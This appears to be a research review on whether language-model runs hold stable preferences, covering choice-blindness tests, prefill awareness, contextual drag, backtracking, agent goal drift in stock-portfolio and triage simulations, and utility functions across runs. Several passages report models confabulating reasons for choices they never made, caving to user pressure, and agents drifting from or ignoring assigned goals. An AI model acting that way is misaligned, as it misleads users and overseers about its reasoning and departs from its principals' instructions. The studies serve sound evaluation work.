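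This is better evidence than Brehm's experiment with household products. The experimenter decided which choices to swap, so Chen and Risen's objection, that a choice may only reveal what someone already liked, can't explain why the swapped pairs differed from the others. The figure for unnoticed swaps is less reliable on its own, because people with weak preferences may be less likely to notice a swap and more likely to change their minds anyway.

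In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu applied the idea to people and models that compare AI-written answers, a common way to produce training data. Fifty people chose the better of two answers and then had to justify their choice, but on some trials the page presented the rejected answer as their choice. They failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. Some justifications praised details found only in the rejected answer, while others still described the answer they had chosen.

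Wu then had fifteen models choose between answers A and B and give their reasons. If a model had chosen B, the next message calmly thanked it for preferring A and asked what made A stronger. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%.

The models had an advantage over the people because their choice and their reasons for it were still in the conversation. When Wu limited the first reply to a label such as "B", the rate at which DeepSeek-R1 accepted false claims rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. The rate also rose significantly in three other models. Six models still detected nearly every false claim, perhaps because they reread the two answers. Wu concludes that some models catch the error by comparing the claim with their earlier wording, without examining their preferences.

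That conclusion is plausible, but DeepSeek-R1 could still read the label "B", so it may have recognized that the user's claim was false and accepted it anyway. Models do go along with users under pressure. When Wu correctly named the models' choice but said that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider, the median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time.

Wu also reports that models accepted more false claims when their first preference was weak. This is unsurprising, but Wu counted a preference as strong if it matched human annotators' choice, and a model can be nearly undecided and still agree with them. The log-odds of A over B would be a better measure of strength, at least for models whose probabilities are available.

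### How a model tells its own words from imposed ones

A model can make an informed guess about whether it chose a word or someone else inserted it, though it can't look this up. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested how Claude models make this guess. Lindsey asked them to read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind, but prefilled their answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, Claude Opus 4.1 typically replied that it was an accident.

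Lindsey then repeated the test, this time adding a pattern associated with bread to the model's activations while it read the original sentence. The visible text was the same, but the model was less likely to disown the word. In one case, it said the word was intentional and made up a reason why bread had come to mind, before conceding that the connection was strange.

Adding the pattern later, while the model read the question about its intention, didn't have a similar effect. Lindsey also tested a pattern for an unrelated word, to check that the match with "bread" mattered. The model's answer must therefore depend partly on activations from before the word appeared. This agrees with the experiments in which swapping the activations stored from a user's request changed whether a model reported interference.

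The model seems to compare the word with what it had been likely to say. If so, "I meant to say that" is closer to a judgement that the word was plausible than to a memory of choosing it. A model should then sometimes deny that it meant an unlikely word it had sampled, and say that it meant a likely word someone else had inserted. If "Finch" and "Wren" had both been likely, it would also be as ready to say it meant one as the other, whichever it had sampled.

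Lindsey warns that these abilities are highly unreliable and that the mechanism could be quite shallow. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, and many of the other Claude models showed it more weakly.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of models on everyday questions, such as whether the model preferred indie games or blockbusters. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in seven different wordings. They then inserted text favouring the other option into the model's earlier words and asked the model whether someone else had written any of them. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never raised a false alarm. With the most helpful prompt, it detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning. When they weren't asked about authorship, models almost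 never mentioned that something was wrong.

Detecting an insertion and resisting it were partly separate. In 32% to 40% of trials, Opus 4.5 either recognised the inserted text as foreign but followed it anyway, or returned to its usual answer while attributing the inserted words to itself. An unfamiliar writing style mainly affected detection, while a conflict with the model's usual preference mainly affected resistance.

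Models also relied on cues that have little to do with authorship. Some were more likely to identify a coding attempt as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 said that nearly all the coding attempts it saw were not its own, including most of the successful ones it had made. A model's statement that it made a certain choice is therefore weak evidence that it did.

### Training models to give fairer reasons

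Fine-tuning can make a model's explanations less biased towards the options it chose. In *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025), Zhuang, Wang and colleagues trained four models on 2,500 examples. Some examples required the model to answer from facts in the prompt. In others, the model assessed the same feature once as part of a chosen option and once as part of a rejected one.

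In one test, each model chose among five options and then described their neutral features. GPT-4o scored each description from −5 (strongly against the option) to +5 (strongly in favour). A fair description of a neutral feature should score about zero.

| Model | Chosen option, before | Rejected options, before | Chosen option, after | Rejected options, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.76 | −2.54 | 0.13 | −0.10 |
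| GPT-4o | 2.30 | −3.00 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.23 | −0.23 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.07 | −3.30 | 0.11 | −0.17 |

The gap between chosen and rejected options shrank by 94.3% on average, though Qwen3 had little bias to remove. In another test, the models had to say which option had which feature. Before training, GPT-4o mini assigned good features correctly 66% of the time when they belonged to the option it had chosen and 34% when they belonged to a rejected one. After training, the figures were 47% and 53%. Across the four models, this kind of bias fell by 81.5% on average.

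Prompts were less reliable at reducing bias. Asking for step-by-step reasoning nearly removed the bias from Qwen3's descriptions but made its bias about feature ownership six times as large.

Fairer descriptions help anyone who relies on a model's advice, but the stated reasons may still not be the real ones. A model could pick an option at random and then describe all five fairly. To find out whether a stated reason produced the choice, a researcher would have to remove the feature named in that reason and see whether the model chose differently.

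### Who is doing the rationalising?

Rationalisation by itself doesn't favour any of the four views of a run. An agent with fixed utilities can be wrong about why it chose something, as the people who chose stockings were, and it may also care about seeming consistent. A new agent created by an early choice could give the same reasons, probably sincerely.

The random-draw view explains snowballing particularly well. People who write that a number isn't prime have usually found a factor, so "no" is evidence that the writer knows one. A model that treats its own "no" as the same kind of evidence will then supply a factor. This is the self-delusion Ortega and colleagues described. A defender of the no-agent view can describe the same process without mentioning a writer, since explanations in the training text usually agree with the answers before them.

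GPT-4 can recognise its false claims in a new session, but this doesn't help decide between the four views either, because they all predict that a wrong answer stops influencing the model once it is out of the context.

Some evidence suggests that something stays fixed during a run. In a study by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 often returned to its usual preference after an argument against it was inserted. But the study used questions selected because the model's preference was stable, so the result is weak evidence about close choices. Scalena and colleagues found that when GPT-OSS 20B solved the same maths problem several times, it mostly considered the same wrong answers along the way. Its apparent hesitation was therefore less random than it looked, but this may not hold for matters of taste, which have no correct answers.

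Wu's version of the face experiment for models stopped before the second choice, which would be the most helpful part. After a model had defended the option it rejected, a researcher could have it choose between the same two options again for a different user. If it now favoured the option it had defended, the reasons might have persuaded it, as they might persuade any reader. To check this, the researcher could copy the run and attribute the same reasons to someone else. If the model's preference shifted only when the reasons appeared to be its own, persuasion couldn't be the whole explanation. A defender of fixed utilities would then have to show that the model was only trying to look consistent.

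## When models persist in an early choice and when they reverse it

Most of the evidence on persistence and reversal comes from arithmetic, puzzles and code, because a model has a good reason to take back a wrong answer and researchers can check whether it did. A few recent experiments study agents that had to switch from one goal to another partway through a run.

### Errors in a running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt contained a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the user named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with the new total. The models replied without writing any reasoning.

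Nearly all the models got the first total right almost every time, but the best model in the first set of tests, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its runs. If a model gets each step right with the same probability $p$, its chance of getting all of the first $t$ steps right is $p^t$. That chance falls to a half at 15 turns if $p$ is about 0.955, which is clearly lower than Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the first step, so its accuracy must have fallen as the run went on.

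Sinha and colleagues measured this with turn accuracy. A new total counts as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if the previous total was wrong. Otherwise one early mistake would make every later total count as wrong. Turn accuracy would also penalize a model for correcting an earlier mistake, but the models could hardly have done this, because without written reasoning even much larger models couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers in one reply.

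Accuracy could fall because the context is long, or because a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that other researchers found that models do worse on longer inputs even if the extra text is blank space. Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning, a narrower use of the term than usual.

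To separate the two, they wrote the history themselves. They replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, and controlled what share of them were wrong. If $a(t, e)$ is the turn accuracy at turn $t$ after a history with a share $e$ of errors, the total drop by turn 100 splits into two parts:

$$a(1) - a(100, e) = \underbrace{a(1) - a(100, 0)}_{\text{long context}} + \underbrace{a(100, 0) - a(100, e)}_{\text{errors in the history}}$$

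The two histories in the last part are equally long and equally artificial, so only the errors can explain the difference between them.

Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, and it kept falling as the share of errors rose. Length reduced larger models' accuracy much less. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly always right at turn 100 after an error-free history. But their accuracy also fell steadily as the researchers added errors.

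Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is the downside of learning from examples. Several correct sums in a prompt help a model do the next one, and a history of wrong sums gives it examples of doing addition badly. They describe the model as drifting towards a personality that makes errors, which is close to the random-draw view. On that view, every wrong total is evidence that a careless person is doing the adding.

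But when the researchers turned on the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier total was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained these models to get the right answer instead of producing the most likely continuation of the text. Another is that the chat format removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so less old text can influence the next answer. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, so they seem to have avoided the effect by ignoring the old mistakes rather than noticing or correcting them.

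### Failed attempts at the same problem

Models have more trouble ignoring an earlier mistake when it is an attempt at the problem they still have to solve. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 11 reasoning models and eight sets of problems in maths, science, general knowledge, code and puzzles. The researchers kept only problems that strong open models solved some of the time. Each model attempted the problems either from scratch or after reading one or two failed solutions. Models given failed solutions were told to check each one step by step before writing a new solution. The failed solutions came from the model itself or from other models, and the researchers had removed the private reasoning behind them.

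The table shows the results for the Game of 24, in which a player has to make 24 from four given numbers using ordinary arithmetic.

| Model | From scratch | After one failed solution | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 77% | 57% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78% | 42% | 39% |
| Nemotron 32B | 80% | 57% | 52% |
| Qwen3 32B | 78% | 43% | 25% |

Cheng and colleagues summarise the drop across their tests as 10 to 20%. That range fits the maths problems fairly well but is too low for some of the other tests. On the general-knowledge questions, one failed solution lowered every open model's score by 23 to 36 percentage points. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers tested only on competition maths, lost about six points at most and sometimes nothing.

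The failed solutions also affected how the models went wrong. Suppose the numbers are 2, 3, 5 and 12. A draft that starts with 12 × 2 reaches 24 too early, with 3 and 5 left over. One correct solution is 12 ÷ (3 − 5 ÷ 2), which needs a different structure from the start. Cheng and colleagues represented each expression as a tree and counted the edits needed to turn one into another. After reading a failed solution, models wrote expressions that were significantly closer to it than those they wrote from scratch.

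Accuracy still dropped substantially on most tasks when the prompt said the draft was wrong and told the model not to copy it. In runs where the model had itself correctly judged the draft to be wrong, Nemotron models recovered much of their accuracy and sometimes did better than from scratch, but GPT-OSS 20B did not. On one set of competition problems, it solved 52% from scratch but 29% after correctly rejecting a draft. Models probably reject wrong drafts more easily on problems they understand, so looking only at these runs should have raised the second figure.

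GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy gradually declined when it kept revising its previous answer, but improved when it solved the problem many times independently and the researchers took the most common answer.

### Answers the model appears to have given

In most of these tests, the model had no particular reason to think the failed solution was its own. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) put wrong answers into the model's earlier turns, then had the user repeat the question without saying that anything was wrong. In a comparison condition, the user suggested the wrong answer.

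GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all became less accurate on problems about geometric shapes, by an average of 37% when a mistake appeared to be their own and 39% when it was the user's. In coding, the drops were 36% and 45%. So mistakes did not reduce accuracy more when they appeared to be the model's own. This is less surprising given how readily models give in to contrary advice.

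The result was different for opinions. The researchers tested models on 56 controversial claims, such as that employers should be allowed to track their staff. Without any earlier answer, the models chose their less favored side less than 5% of the time. This rose to 18% when the user supported that side, and to 28% when it appeared as the models' own earlier answer. The models seem to have sometimes dropped strong preferences to match an answer they never gave.

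Some of those preferences may have been weak, though. Nam and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, which multiplies the log-odds between two tokens by ten. A model that says "yes" 60% of the time at temperature 1 would say it about 98% of the time at 0.1. The low baseline could therefore reflect either firm opinions or slight leanings, and a small influence could completely reverse a slight leaning.

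Another of their experiments comes close to testing the effect of a real sampled choice. They asked each model an open-ended question 50 times at temperature 1, picked one of its answers at random, and put that answer into the history as its reply to earlier copies of the question. Then they asked the question another 50 times. On one set of real users' questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 49 different answers out of 50 at first, but only eight when the history contained five copies of its own answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 42 to 18, while GPT-4.1 only fell from 48 to 46.

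The models could easily have drawn any of the other answers, so this is good evidence that an early draw can narrow what a model says later. It is weak evidence about preferences, because the researchers counted any difference in wording as a different answer, and because seeing the same question get the same reply five times strongly encourages a model to give that reply again.

### Why one study found immunity and the others did not

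Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on were immune to earlier mistakes in one study but sometimes lost half their accuracy or more in another. The difference may come from the tasks and the kinds of error. It can't come from the choice of model or the removal of earlier reasoning, because Sinha and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both tested the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions and both left earlier reasoning out of the context.

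| Study | What the model sees | What it has to do next | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Up to 100 short answers, some or all wrong | Add one more number | No effect in Qwen3 |
| Cheng and colleagues | One or two complete failed solutions | Check them, then solve the same problem | Large drops in open models, small ones in the best closed models |
| Nam and colleagues | The same wrong answer, often several times | Answer the same question, with no warning | A drop in Gemini 2.5 Pro |

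A wrong total is just a number with no argument behind it, and a model that can write out its working doesn't need it. A failed solution to a hard problem is often plausible and offers an approach the model might have tried anyway. The instructions in *Contextual Drag* also forced models to read the draft closely, whereas the Qwen3 models in the running-sum task could ignore their earlier answers.

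Rechecking earlier work can introduce new errors, even in simple sums. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the previous total before continuing, the Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and often made new errors while checking. Gemma 3 models, which wrote out their steps when prompted to, did better in the early turns, but the checks were so long that these models ran out of context sooner.

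Results for Gemini 2.5 Pro also differ between studies. In *Contextual Drag*, it lost at most five points after one failed solution, but Nam and colleagues found a clear drop. Their prompts didn't ask the model to check anything, and they limited its reasoning to 2,048 tokens. The two studies also used different problems, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

The studies are therefore compatible. Reasoning protects a model more when it can start again from the facts than when it starts from a flawed attempt. A good test would give the model Game of 24 problems with either a complete failed solution or just a wrong final answer, each with and without instructions to check it, and keep everything else the same.

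### Teaching a model to take back a step

People usually replace their mistakes with corrections before they publish, so a model that learns from finished text is trained on few examples of someone changing course in the middle of an argument.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the training text includes such examples. They trained small models from scratch on computer-generated word problems in which some quantities depend on others. A typical mistake was to start calculating a quantity before having the numbers needed for it. For example, a model might start calculating a school's total number of backpacks before working out how many classrooms the school has.

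Even in models trained only on perfect solutions, a simple readout of the model's internal activity could detect these mistakes. After a model named a quantity too early, the readout detected the problem about 60% of the time. Ye and colleagues used such a readout to make the model go back one sentence and sample again after each detected mistake. Finding a good step was much harder than detecting a bad one, and accuracy on the hardest problems in one set rose only from 78% to 80%.

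They then added mistakes to the training solutions. Before each step, with a fixed probability, they inserted a quantity that the model couldn't calculate yet and a marker for going back, followed by the correct step. When that probability was one half, accuracy on the same problems rose to about 95%. The comparison was fair because both models trained on the same number of tokens, and the one trained with mistakes had fewer problems to learn from.

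Training on so many mistakes doesn't teach a model to make them, because the mistakes are spread over many wrong options. Suppose that at some step there are two correct quantities to calculate next and eight wrong ones. Even if half of all continuations are wrong, each correct quantity comes next 25% of the time, and each wrong one only about 6%. A model that favours likely tokens will therefore usually pick a correct one. Models trained with a 20% probability of inserted mistakes had learned to retract a step when they needed to, but they seldom needed to, and went back less than 0.3 times per problem on average.

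This skill was hard to add later to a model that had trained only on perfect solutions. Fine-tuning a small number of extra weights did not teach it, but retraining all the weights on enough corrected mistakes did. The models were small and the problems were artificial, so the exact numbers don't carry over to commercial models.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to reverse an early choice. Sinha and colleagues trace the idea to 2015 work by Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues, who wanted language models to learn from their own outputs as well as from other people's text. During this training, a model sometimes takes a wrong step, abandons it, and still reaches the right answer. Rewarding the answer also rewards the change of course, even if nobody wrote an example of it. This is how phrases such as "wait" and "let me double-check" became so common in the text of reasoning models.

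### How often models change course

Reasoning models devote much of their text to reviewing their own reasoning. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) counts a step as reflective if the model explicitly monitors, evaluates or revises its own reasoning. Such steps often made up around a third or more of the total. Their share was highest on the easiest of the four sets of maths problems, so models don't seem to reserve reflection for harder problems.

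Most of this reflection doesn't change the model's answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that once a model has proposed an answer, later steps rarely overturn it, and that training raises accuracy mainly by improving the first answer. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five failed answers by checking them afterwards, and all five corrections were to formatting. Boppana and colleagues also found few clear turning points in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

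Backtracking could still be useful despite these figures. A model may abandon several bad approaches before it proposes its first answer, and researchers who count only changes to that answer will miss those reversals. How often a model admits a mistake is also a poor measure of how often it corrects one. A model trained with the method in *Reflective Recovery* (2026) wrote "I was wrong" 88 times on a set of competition problems, while a model trained in a more standard way wrote it 60 times. Both checked their work about equally often. The extra admissions could reflect better error detection, more errors or a new habit of speech.

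Agents that use software seem to notice their own mistakes even less. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents caught their own mistake in only about one run in seven when nothing was visibly broken. They usually noticed a mistake only after an error message. The table shows how often the next step was wrong.

| Task | After a correct step | After a wrong step |
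|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Using a computer | 5.3% | 58.1% |

Part of this gap must come from difficulty, because a hard stretch of a task can cause several mistakes in a row. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews a set of repeated runs in which one unusual tool call made another 22.7 percentage points more likely, even after adjusting for the model and the task. The experiments with edited histories also suggest that at least some of the effect is causal.

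The table also shows that the step after a wrong one was correct about 60% of the time in software engineering. But a correct next step doesn't necessarily reverse the mistake. An agent can misidentify which file it should change and then edit the wrong file without making another error.

Models may repeat a failed action even after seeing an error message. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that all six small models it tested became more likely to write exactly the same tool call after seeing the failed call and the error it produced. The average increase was 17.38 nats, or a factor of about 35 million, though from a very low starting point. When the models always took their most likely token, they repeated the call word for word in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the text of the call in the context, and the content of the error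 message made little difference.

The simplest mechanism on the no-agent view is that text becomes more likely because it is already in the context. An agent with settled preferences would have no obvious reason to repeat a command that has just failed.

### From mistakes to goals

A model that repeats an error may still have the goal of answering correctly. The best evidence on how early choices shape later preferences therefore comes from experiments in which an agent's early actions affect which goal it pursues.

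Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a simulated stock portfolio. The instructions gave each agent the main goal of minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. But they told it to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size, and only then switch to the main goal and sell its high-emission stocks. The researchers varied how long the profit-maximising phase lasted.

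Three of the four models drifted substantially from the main goal, and all drifted more after a longer first phase. GPT-4o mini was already drifting after 16 simulated quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to the goal almost perfectly, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. The agents were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at choosing new ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, bought almost entirely low-emission stocks after the switch but kept many of its old stocks.

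Most of the drift disappeared when Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token, so length alone didn't explain it. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of these replies, which suggests that agents were imitating their earlier behaviour. But an agent that imitates random strings can't trade at all, and the scoring counts that as drift, so this result shows a tendency to imitate rather than the adoption of a new goal.

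The researchers also let two models continue each other's runs. GPT-4o mini drifted less after a first phase by Claude 3.5 Sonnet than after its own. Claude's purchases drifted after a first phase by GPT-4o mini, but never after its own. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, but later work found a much clearer effect.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with newer models. They measured drift from the money an agent held in stocks that fit its assigned goal and in stocks that didn't:

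$$\text{drift} = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{\text{fitting} - \text{non-fitting}}{\text{total}}$$

In the basic test, the agent's goal was to maximise profits by investing in stocks, but stakeholders sent messages urging it to care about the environment. If the agent had invested everything, its drift was the share held in the wrong stocks. The newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

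The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash typically identified the right goal but did not pursue it effectively. In a related test with a planned change of goal, models put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. This looks more like a failure to undo earlier actions than a new preference, since an agent that had come to prefer low emissions would have invested the new money differently.

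In another test, each agent pursued profits for 15 quarters. The researchers then rewrote its original instructions to say that the goal was to minimise emissions, and the agent continued from its own history. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, while the reasoning version of Claude usually switched.

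This is some of the best evidence that an agent's own actions can outweigh its instructions. But the rewritten text is misleading, because it shows an agent ignoring its stated goal for 15 quarters without anyone objecting. A model could reasonably infer that the instructions were out of date, or that it was writing as someone who disregards them. A visible message announcing the change would have made the test fairer.

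The effect also depended on the setting. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation in which agents ordered patients in an emergency room. The agents' goal was to put insured patients first, but they faced pressure to put the sickest first. After taking over from a drifting agent, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift from the assigned goal. Starting afresh may be easier in this setting because sorting a list is simpler than managing a portfolio and there are no old investments to sell.

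In all these experiments, someone else set the agent's goals, so no agent began by sampling one of two goals it liked equally. To test whether such a choice persists, researchers could tell an agent that profits and low emissions are equally acceptable goals and let it choose one. After 15 quarters, they could give it an empty portfolio and ask it to choose again. If it still favoured its first goal, stocks left over from earlier quarters couldn't be the reason.

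### What makes persistence or reversal more likely

Repetition makes persistence more likely. Nam and colleagues tested three small open models on six sets of multiple-choice questions. One planted wrong answer lowered their accuracy by 10% to 42%, and five lowered it by 24% to 62%. The models also gave the planted answer more often as it was repeated. When Gemma 2 9B got a difficult science question wrong, its answer matched the planted one 70% of the time after two repetitions and 99% after ten. Picking a wrong option at random would match it 33% of the time.

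Nam and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a model's initial accuracy on a question and its accuracy after seeing wrong answers, and the correlation generally weakened with repetition. A model that strongly favors one answer at first may therefore still abandon it.

A model is more likely to reverse an earlier choice when it can no longer see it. Gemma 3 12B kept accurate running totals for longer when Sinha and colleagues showed it only the most recent turns. This works for sums because each total depends only on the previous one, but an agent halfway through a large program still needs the code it has written. Cheng and colleagues removed less, having the model filter a failed solution to keep only the correct and useful steps before trying again. On one set of maths problems, Nemotron 32B then solved 92%, compared with 65% after seeing the unfiltered solution and 80% from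 scratch. On a coding task, filtering helped Qwen3 32B, but it still scored 13 points lower than it did from scratch.

Training can also make reversal more likely. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B to start again from scratch whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. Its accuracy after a failed solution rose from 18% to 41% on one set of competition problems, compared with 52% without any draft, but it became worse at using correct drafts. Nam and colleagues used reinforcement learning with planted mistakes, which made models much better at resisting such mistakes but did not reliably help them correct their own over several attempts. To correct its own answer, a model has to solve a problem it has just failed to solve, while resisting a planted mistake only requires it to do as well as it would have without the mistake.

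Clear instructions help agents return to an assigned goal. When GPT-5 mini took over from a drifting agent in the stock simulation, it recovered completely only if it was explicitly told to use the whole budget, including the stocks it already held. This suggests some apparent drift is just uncertainty about what the instructions cover.

An earlier reversal may also make the next one easier. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Some types of error are easier to fix, which would produce the same pattern. But a history containing a mistake and its repair also gives the model an example of changing course, like the corrected solutions that Ye and colleagues used for training.

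## Can one utility function cover many different runs?

Suppose a model names a program Finch in 60 runs and Wren in 40. One utility function for the whole model could explain this if it gives Finch slightly higher utility than Wren and the choices are noisy. So could 100 separate functions, one for each run, if 60 of them rank Finch first. Both explanations fit the 100 names equally well, but they lead to different predictions about what each run will prefer next.

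### What the function could belong to

A utility function could belong to the weights, to the weights with a particular prompt, to one run, or to one moment in a run. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review a similar debate about which part of a language model, if any, is a mind. They describe a standard from the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman, which is to look for something whose behaviour is predicted well by a fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. This standard also works for utilities.

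A utility function over 50 options contains 50 numbers, so giving each of 1,000 runs its own function takes 50,000 numbers. Most runs contain too few choices to estimate their 50 numbers.

A single utility function for the model's weights takes the least work to fit, and it can predict preferences in unsampled runs. It captures the preferences that nearly all runs share, such as ranking saved lives above money, but misses those that depend on context.

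Letting the utility function depend on the prompt captures much of that variation. In *Stable Personas* (2026), researchers assigned models personas of different intensities. The persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in the models' descriptions of themselves, and differences between conversations under identical conditions accounted for 6.8%. These percentages depend on how far apart the personas were, so they support one function per prompt less strongly than they appear to. If the personas had been half as far apart, the same differences between conversations would have made up about 22% of the variance. The study also measured traits rather than choices, and a model can describe itself the same way in two runs but choose differently.

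In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers attributes what he calls quasi-desires to a thread, a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. The hardware is a poor candidate for having these quasi-desires, because a company may send successive messages in a conversation to different data centres, and one chip may process several conversations at once. A separate utility function for each thread can explain why one run keeps favouring Python and another keeps favouring Go, but it can't predict a new run's preferences until that run has made some choices.

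A conversation can also switch models partway through. Chalmers counts the result as one thread, while Beckmann and Butlin think it probably contains successive minds. In their example, Claude is writing a line that rhymes with "grab it", and its activations already represent "rabbit" before the line begins. If another model takes over after two words, it computes its own activations from the text and may end the line with "habit" instead. Such a switch is a useful test for utilities because it changes the weights but keeps the text, so a preference that survives must come from the text or from something the two models share.

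A separate utility function for each moment always fits, since any set of probabilities ranks the options, so it predicts nothing about the next moment. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that too little connects a model's successive steps for any lasting mind to span them. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the connections are very rich. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 signals from earlier positions. But the weights and the text determine all those signals, so anyone predicting the model's choices needs nothing else.

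We could also assign a utility function to each character, since one character can appear in many runs and one run can contain several characters. A model's helpful assistant might have the same utilities in thousands of runs, while the villain a user talks the model into playing has different ones. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which Lu and colleagues had models play 275 roles and compared the models' activations across roles. Four dimensions captured 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, but it took 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. If a role's position on these dimensions also determined its utilities, one formula could cover many runs with only a few extra numbers for each.

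*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (Yoshizawa and Kanai, 2026) distinguishes selves by their memories, beliefs and goals, regardless of how they came to have them. By that standard, two runs that reach the same memories, beliefs and goals by different routes could share a self, and hence a utility function. Memory can also connect runs directly. An agent that saves its choice of Python in a file and reads the file the next day carries an early sampled choice into a new run, so the second run is poor evidence of the preferences that come from the weights alone.

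### What averages hide

Suppose a model chooses between A and B five times in each run, and 60% of its choices across all runs are A. If the choices are independent, the number of As per run has a mean of 3 and a variance of 5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 1.2. If the first choice determines the rest, 60% of runs contain five As and 40% contain none. The mean is still 3, but the variance is 0.6 × (5 − 3)² + 0.4 × (0 − 3)² = 6.

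The last column of the table adds runs that balance their choices, so that each contains exactly three As.

| Number of As in a run | Independent choices | First draw fixes the rest | Balanced choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 40% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 35% | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| Variance | 1.2 | 6 | 0 |

If every pair of choices in a run has the same correlation $\rho$, one formula covers all three cases:

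$$\text{variance} = 5 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 \times (1 + 4\rho)$$

The correlation $\rho$ is 0 when the choices are independent, 1 when the first draw fixes the rest, and −0.25 when the choices balance. A survey that asks one question per run can find 60% in all three cases, and more runs won't distinguish them because single answers contain no information about $\rho$. Because of de Finetti's theorem, even a variance of 6 doesn't show whether the first draw selected an agent or changed one.

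Real models sometimes balance their choices. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same question 30 times in separate chats and 30 times in one chat. When asked for a random digit, GPT-4o picked 7 in 70% of the separate chats. In the single chat, where it could see its earlier answers, it picked each digit about 10% of the time.

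When asked repeatedly for a random choice, GPT-4o gave its most common answer an average of 77% of the time in separate chats, but 29% of the time in a single chat. For opinion questions, that share fell from 89% to 68%. Across all eight models, the average drop was 41 percentage points for random choices and 27 for opinions. Vo and colleagues suggest that an answer reflects a genuine preference if it stays about as common in a single chat. That seems plausible for a question about the 2024 US election, on which GPT-4o kept choosing Biden over Trump. A drop is harder to interpret, because someone asked "What's your favourite ice cream?" for the tenth time may assume that the questioner wants a new answer.

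A fixed set of odds for each run can't explain this balancing. A character who likes variety could behave this way, but a single utility for each digit would not capture that character's preferences.

### Consistent runs that form a circle

Suppose a third of runs rank A over B over C, a third rank B over C over A, and a third rank C over A over B. Each run's preferences are transitive. But two thirds of runs prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so the pooled majority preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for voters in 1785.

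How often the circle appears depends on how a researcher asks. If all three questions come in the same run, and the run keeps its ranking, no set of answers is circular. If each question comes in a new run, the chance of a circular set is

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 + \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Coin tosses would produce a circle only a quarter of the time, so asking the questions separately can make perfectly consistent runs look less coherent than random answers.

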